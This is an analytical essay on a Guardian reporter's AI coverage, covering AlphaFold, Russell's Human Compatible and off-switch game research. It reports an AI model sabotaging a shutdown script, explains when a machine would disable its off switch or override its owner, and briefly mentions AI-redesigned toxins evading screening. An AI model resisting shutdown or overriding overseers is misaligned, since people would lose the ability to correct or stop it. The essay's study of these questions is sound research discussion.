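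AlphaFold's score of 25 out of 43 counts the proteins for which its prediction beat everyone else's, so even a poor prediction would count if the others were worse. One Slashdot reader thought it meant that AlphaFold had got 25 proteins right and 18 wrong, and said that a school would have called this a fail. Another reader worried that AlphaFold would put the PhDs in their laboratory out of work. Neither of the Guardian passages on the page mentions that or any other danger.

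The 2020 version did much better by an absolute standard. DeepMind said it had determined about two-thirds of the proteins in that year's contest about as accurately as laboratory experiments do, Science Focus reported. The contest's judges set an extra test to make sure. Andrei Lupas, an evolutionary biologist, had spent about ten years on a protein whose structure he couldn't interpret, and with AlphaFold's prediction he worked it out in half an hour. "I don't know how they do it," he told Science admiringly, in a remark that Smithsonian Magazine repeated. Loomis could have said much the same about Compas, but Lupas could check the answer against laboratory data.

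Smithsonian Magazine cites Sample's 2020 Guardian report as its source for experts' hopes of designer medicines, better crops and new ways to break down plastic, and for DeepMind's work with groups studying malaria and other diseases. The magazine's own list of what AlphaFold couldn't handle includes proteins with repetitive sequences and groups of proteins that work together. By July 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for nearly every protein known to science, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), a page the company later updated.

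Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, the day after Hinton won his share of the physics prize. Because of Hinton, the dangers of AI were part of the physics story from the start. Hassabis had also signed the statement on extinction, but the chemistry committee was honouring a useful tool, so a reporter would have had to add the warning to the story.

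The other half of the chemistry prize went to David Baker of the University of Washington, who uses software to design proteins that don't exist in nature. The same kind of software can help design poisons, so there was a more specific danger to ask about. In 2025 researchers led by Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that the screening software used by DNA manufacturers missed many of them. The team helped close most of the gap before publishing.

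### How far the industry supplied the story

*An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen and Nielsen's 2018 study for the Reuters Institute, provides a comparison for these reports. It found that British coverage of AI centred on companies and often amplified their claims about AI's value. A third of articles relied on industry sources, six times as many as relied on government, according to the Oxford Martin School's summary, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). Journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to a problem, according to the same summary. Academics made up about 17% of sources, according to the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*

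"Computer says no" is almost the reverse of this pattern. It announces no product, quotes mostly academics, and is entirely about whether people should be using these systems. The study found that left-leaning outlets gave more attention to ethics and discrimination, so the feature is less unusual for the Guardian than it would have been for a right-leaning paper.

The AlphaGo Zero report fits the study's description well in how it orders its sources. Sample quotes a respectable range of people: two from DeepMind, two academics from elsewhere and the president of the American Go Association. But the outsiders don't appear until the thirteenth paragraph, after Hassabis and Silver have explained what the result means. The report also ends with Hassabis's hope that programs like this will soon work alongside scientists and doctors.

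DeepMind is difficult to cover in any other way because it announces its results in scientific journals and so decides what there is to report. Nature published the papers on AlphaGo Zero, FunSearch and, in January 2026, the genetics model AlphaGenome. FunSearch (Google DeepMind, 2023) uses a language model to suggest solutions to mathematical problems and an automatic checker to throw out the bad ones. Science Media Centre Spain's *AlphaGenome, an AI tool from Google, predicts the impact of variations* (2026) reports that AlphaGenome matched or beat existing models in 25 of 26 tests, and notes that the study's authors work for Google DeepMind. Nature's reviewers check whether such results are sound, but they have much less reason to ask who might misuse them, so that question falls to reporters.

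## His book review and podcast episodes on AI

In his 2019 Guardian review of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, Sample judged the argument himself instead of reporting other people's views. He called Russell's case "convincing" and the book the year's most important on AI. He does not endorse a scientist's warning so plainly in any of his news reports.

Russell objects to giving machines a fixed goal because nobody can write down everything people care about, so a powerful enough machine will sacrifice whatever the goal leaves out. Someone can accept this argument and still expect things to turn out well. Russell himself calls the risks "neither minimal nor insuperable" in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article he drew from a chapter of the book.

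Sample also recommended *Human Compatible* in the Guardian's Books of the Year, and the publisher printed his comment in the paperback. There he is a little more careful, writing that Russell tackles "what he believes to be a fundamental flaw" in AI. The words "what he believes" attribute the opinion to Russell, though three words in a blurb may not mean much.

Sample was less independent in describing Russell's opponents. He wrote that many researchers "ridicule such fears" and that the debate was close to "tribalism". Russell uses the same word in his article, where he suspects AI researchers of closing ranks against what they see as an attack on their field. Some were dismissive, such as Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who compared worrying about superintelligent AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. But other critics had serious arguments, and a reader who hears mainly about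 ridicule will underrate them.

The review focuses more on gradual enfeeblement than on sudden destruction. People could hand over so much to machines that they lose the ability to run their own affairs, even if every machine did exactly what its users wanted. An off switch would be little help, because by then people couldn't manage without the machines.

### Why an unsure machine would let people stop it

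The review also summarises Russell's proposed remedy for machines that resist control. A machine that is certain of its goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody gave it an instinct for survival, because, as Russell likes to say, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Russell would instead build machines that try to give people what they want but are unsure what that is.

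Suppose such a machine is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once yields 2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10), and switching itself off yields 0. The machine can also propose the action and wait. If the owner always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and switches the machine off when it is bad, so waiting yields 6 on average (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0). The machine therefore does best by waiting and leaving her able to switch it off.

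Russell and three colleagues proved a general version of this in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). If the person judges perfectly, a machine that serves her never does worse by letting her decide, and it does strictly better if it is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The gain comes from the information in her decision. If she decided by tossing a coin, waiting would yield only 1 in the example above, and the machine would do better to act.

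### When the machine would stop asking

A short review has to simplify this, but the claim that such a machine would never object to being shut down is too strong. It holds only if the machine stays unsure and the person is a reliable judge. If the owner is wrong one time in ten, whether the action is good or bad, waiting yields 5 instead of 6, which is still better than acting. But a machine that starts out more confident gains less from waiting, so fewer human mistakes are enough to eliminate the gain.

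| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking a perfect judge | Asking stops paying if the judge errs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% of the time |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% of the time |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% of the time |

In this example, asking helps the machine only if the person is wrong less often than the machine's own best guess would be. A machine that is completely certain gains nothing by asking, and loses if there is any chance the person will stop it by mistake.

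Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this, giving the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery school alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. They also found that designers can't solve the problem by making a machine as unsure as possible, because a machine with no idea what people want is useless. They assumed that the machine can learn what the person wants only from her decision about the switch. If it has other ways to find out, it might disable the switch first and investigate afterwards.

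In the philosopher Sven Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), a robot assistant named Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking yields 40 on average and asking first yields 40.5 if she answers accurately, so Rob does better not to ask if her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time. That is a low threshold, because people mishear each other, lie and deceive themselves about what they want.

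Overruling a person who is making a mistake is sometimes right, as the toddler example shows, and Neth accepts that Rob's choice looks fine if Rob started with sensible beliefs about Alice. But Russell's proposal was attractive because designers would no longer have to specify a goal perfectly. If safety now depends on the machine's starting beliefs about people, the proposal has a serious problem, because designers have to get those beliefs right instead, and Neth sees no reason to think this is easier.

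Uncertainty is also hard to preserve, because a machine that learns what people want becomes surer of it. This is harmless if what it learns is correct, but if it becomes confident of something false, it will treat its owner's protests as mistakes. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) gives examples in which programmers' errors in describing the possible goals remove the machine's reason to obey a shutdown command.

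Even a perfectly rational person isn't always enough. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, describes an assistant that has obtained code to delete a user's files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the code suits. The computer's system and the code are each equally likely to be old or new. Code that suits the computer is worth 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. New code crashes the old system, for a payoff of −5, while old code merely fails on the new system, for a payoff of −1.

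If the assistant always asks, the user does best by refusing on the old system and approving on the new one, which yields 1 on average. The pair do better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which could do real damage. If the assistant tells the user which kind of code it has, she can make every decision correctly, for an average of 2. But Garber and colleagues found that giving the user more information, or letting the two exchange short messages, can make the assistant ask less often.

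All these results concern idealised machines that calculate the value of each option. Neth notes that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to this calculation. The off-switch argument is therefore a promising idea for building safe machines, but it gives little reason to assume that the machines people are building now will be safe.

### Mitchell's objection and Russell's answers

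The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell rejected both the problem and the remedy. In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, Mitchell (2019) criticized Russell's example of a machine that is told to restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides to get rid of all the people. She thought it incoherent to imagine a machine with far more general wisdom than any human but no common sense. In her view, human intelligence is a single system in which emotions, social judgment and even supposed defects help each other work. Nobody could insert a goal into such a mind from outside. Its goals would develop with the rest of it as it lived in human society, and its common sense would restrain it.

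Mitchell also thought that general-purpose AI would take "many decades, if not centuries". That forecast has held up poorly, since chatbots that can discuss almost any subject and write working software arrived within about four years. Her argument about common sense has held up better, because these systems learn from vast amounts of human writing and pick up much of what people take for granted. Most of them could easily explain why it would be wrong to kill everyone to clean up the atmosphere.

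Russell's article responds to the roboticist Rodney Brooks rather than to Mitchell, but their objections are similar. Brooks doubted that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the trouble it was causing. Russell answers that the program might understand the trouble and carry on anyway, because its goal doesn't take the trouble into account. Similarly, a self-driving car doesn't start refusing to go to certain addresses as it becomes a better driver.

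This is right about a machine that pursues a fixed goal, but Mitchell argues that a generally intelligent machine wouldn't be like that. Their disagreement is about whether a machine that understands human values will also be guided by them. Today's chatbots suggest that we can't assume it will. The Stanford study of flattering chatbots found that they endorsed harmful behaviour, although the same systems can usually explain why it is wrong.

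Russell had a better answer to Yann LeCun, who said that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. Russell replied that staying switched on is useful for almost any goal. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American group that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes sabotaged a script meant to shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. The tests were artificial, and o3 may have learned in training that finishing the task earns a reward. But that is close to what Russell predicted, because a system that resists shutdown in order to finish a task doesn't need an instinct for self-preservation.

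Russell asks what people would do if they discovered an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. But astronomers could calculate the asteroid's path, and nobody can make a similar calculation for superintelligent AI, so the comparison is a better argument for starting research early than for any particular level of alarm.

### The interview with Russell

Sample also interviewed Russell for The Guardian's Science Weekly in *why now is the time to start thinking about superintelligent AI*, released on 18 October 2019. According to the episode notes, the interview covers how AI reached this point and how people can make sure the machines benefit them. The notes also describe Russell as much less worried about the outlook for AI in 1995, when his textbook first appeared, than he was by 2019.

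Russell's change of mind matters more than another quotation about the end of civilisation. The textbook's first edition ended with a section on what would happen if the field succeeded, and reached no firm conclusion. By 2013 Russell was convinced that this was possibly the most important question facing humanity. Knowing this, a listener can ask whether the evidence had changed or only the speed of progress. News reports rarely have room for such history. Sample's 2017 report on the killer-drone film didn't need it, because Russell's argument there was about components that engineers already had.

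Long interviews also preserve a scientist's caveats. Russell writes in the book that he once told a private meeting, off the record, that superintelligent AI might arrive within his children's lifetime. According to Physics Today's review, the Daily Telegraph published the remark within two hours, illustrated with rampaging Terminator robots. An hour of careful explanation can't prevent such coverage, but people who have heard the explanation are harder to mislead.

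On the other hand, when an episode has only one guest, the presenter has to raise all the objections. The weapons reports, by contrast, included the Foreign Office as an opposing voice. The notes for the Russell episode start from his concern and focus on what to do about it. Lovelace first heard of Russell on the programme, then read his book and gave it five out of five in *Human compatible book review*. It was the first book on AI that Lovelace had read, so Sample's questions may be the only challenge to Russell that some listeners hear.

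### Is AI making people stupid?

By 2025 Sample was asking about AI tools that his listeners already used. In an episode on whether AI is making people stupid, he spoke to Sam Gilbert, a cognitive neuroscientist at University College London. Russell's book had raised a similar fear, that AI would enfeeble people, but researchers could now run experiments on the question.

The best-known experiment came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, divided 54 people into three groups of 18 to write essays. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and the third had no help. Everyone wrote in three sessions while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. Eighteen of them returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written unaided could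 use it.

The ChatGPT group showed the weakest links between activity in different parts of the brain. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and were the worst at quoting from them. In the fourth session, those who gave up ChatGPT didn't fully catch up. Kosmyna and colleagues concluded that relying on a chatbot builds up a "cognitive debt".

Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reported that other scientists quickly urged caution. The most detailed criticism came later, in a comment on the MIT paper by Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026). They calculated that a study like this needs about 159 people for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The MIT study had 54, which is too few even for the more usual 80% chance. Some comparisons between essay topics relied on only two to four essays per group. The MIT team also ran up to a thousand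 statistical tests on the brain recordings without explaining clearly how they had allowed for chance findings.

The search-engine group's results are a bigger problem for the idea of cognitive debt. If handing over more work steadily weakens the mind, this group should have done worse than those with no help, but they quoted their essays just as well. Weaker links between brain areas may also just mean that people were less motivated or focused on something else. It is also unsurprising that people can't quote sentences they didn't write. The fourth session comes closest to testing for lasting harm, but it involved just 18 people, and they had already written about the same topics.

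Gilbert was a sensible guest because he had already resisted the alarming interpretation of the MIT results. In July 2025 he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that people had feared the same of Google not long before, and he asked for care in interpreting the results. Old panics are weak evidence about a new technology, since a chatbot can write an essay that a search engine could only find. Still, Gilbert, Sample's only expert in 2025, wanted to reduce the alarm, unlike the only expert in 2019, who was raising it.

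There is better evidence that the worry has some basis. Hamsa Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school pupils, some of whom used a chatbot while practising mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot did better during practice but scored 17% lower than their classmates in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. This suggests that the harm depends on whether pupils do the thinking themselves, which schools and companies can influence.

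### Delusions, and surveillance at work

On 3 September 2026, Sample recorded a live podcast episode at the London Podcast Festival with his co-host Madeleine Finlay and their Guardian colleague Michael Safi. They discussed chatbot users who had come to believe that they had brought a chatbot to life or made a great scientific discovery with one. Safi had met some of these people, and the Guardian put their number in the hundreds. The paper released the episode on 13 September.

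Hundreds of cases show that some chatbot users develop delusions, but not how often or why. Some people develop delusions without any chatbot, and many of them now have one to talk to. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million users, that would be about 560,000 people, but we can't tell from the figure how many were already ill. Chatbots plausibly make some of them worse, because a system that agrees with almost everything is bad for someone who is losing touch with reality.

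The live episode also differed from the interview with Russell because Safi is a reporter, and the event marked the return of his Guardian podcast series. Kings Place's event page, *The Guardian Science Weekly x Black Box*, called the delusions "only the most extreme edge of something much bigger". That may be true, but the page was also promoting the podcast. The episode ran for 82 minutes, about five times the usual length, so Safi had time to describe how a person comes to hold such a delusion, which a news report can seldom do. Long accounts of individuals make the harm easier to understand, but they can also make it seem more common than it is.

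In October 2026 Sample presented an episode on bosses who use AI to monitor their workers minute by minute. Like the Houston teachers in his 2017 feature, these workers are affected by a system they never chose to use. His podcasts had moved from future machines to effects on people, but he was already writing about such effects before he interviewed Russell. In 2019 hardly any of his listeners had used a chatbot like ChatGPT, so Sample had little to report about its effects on them. That could explain the shift in his podcasts without any change in his views.
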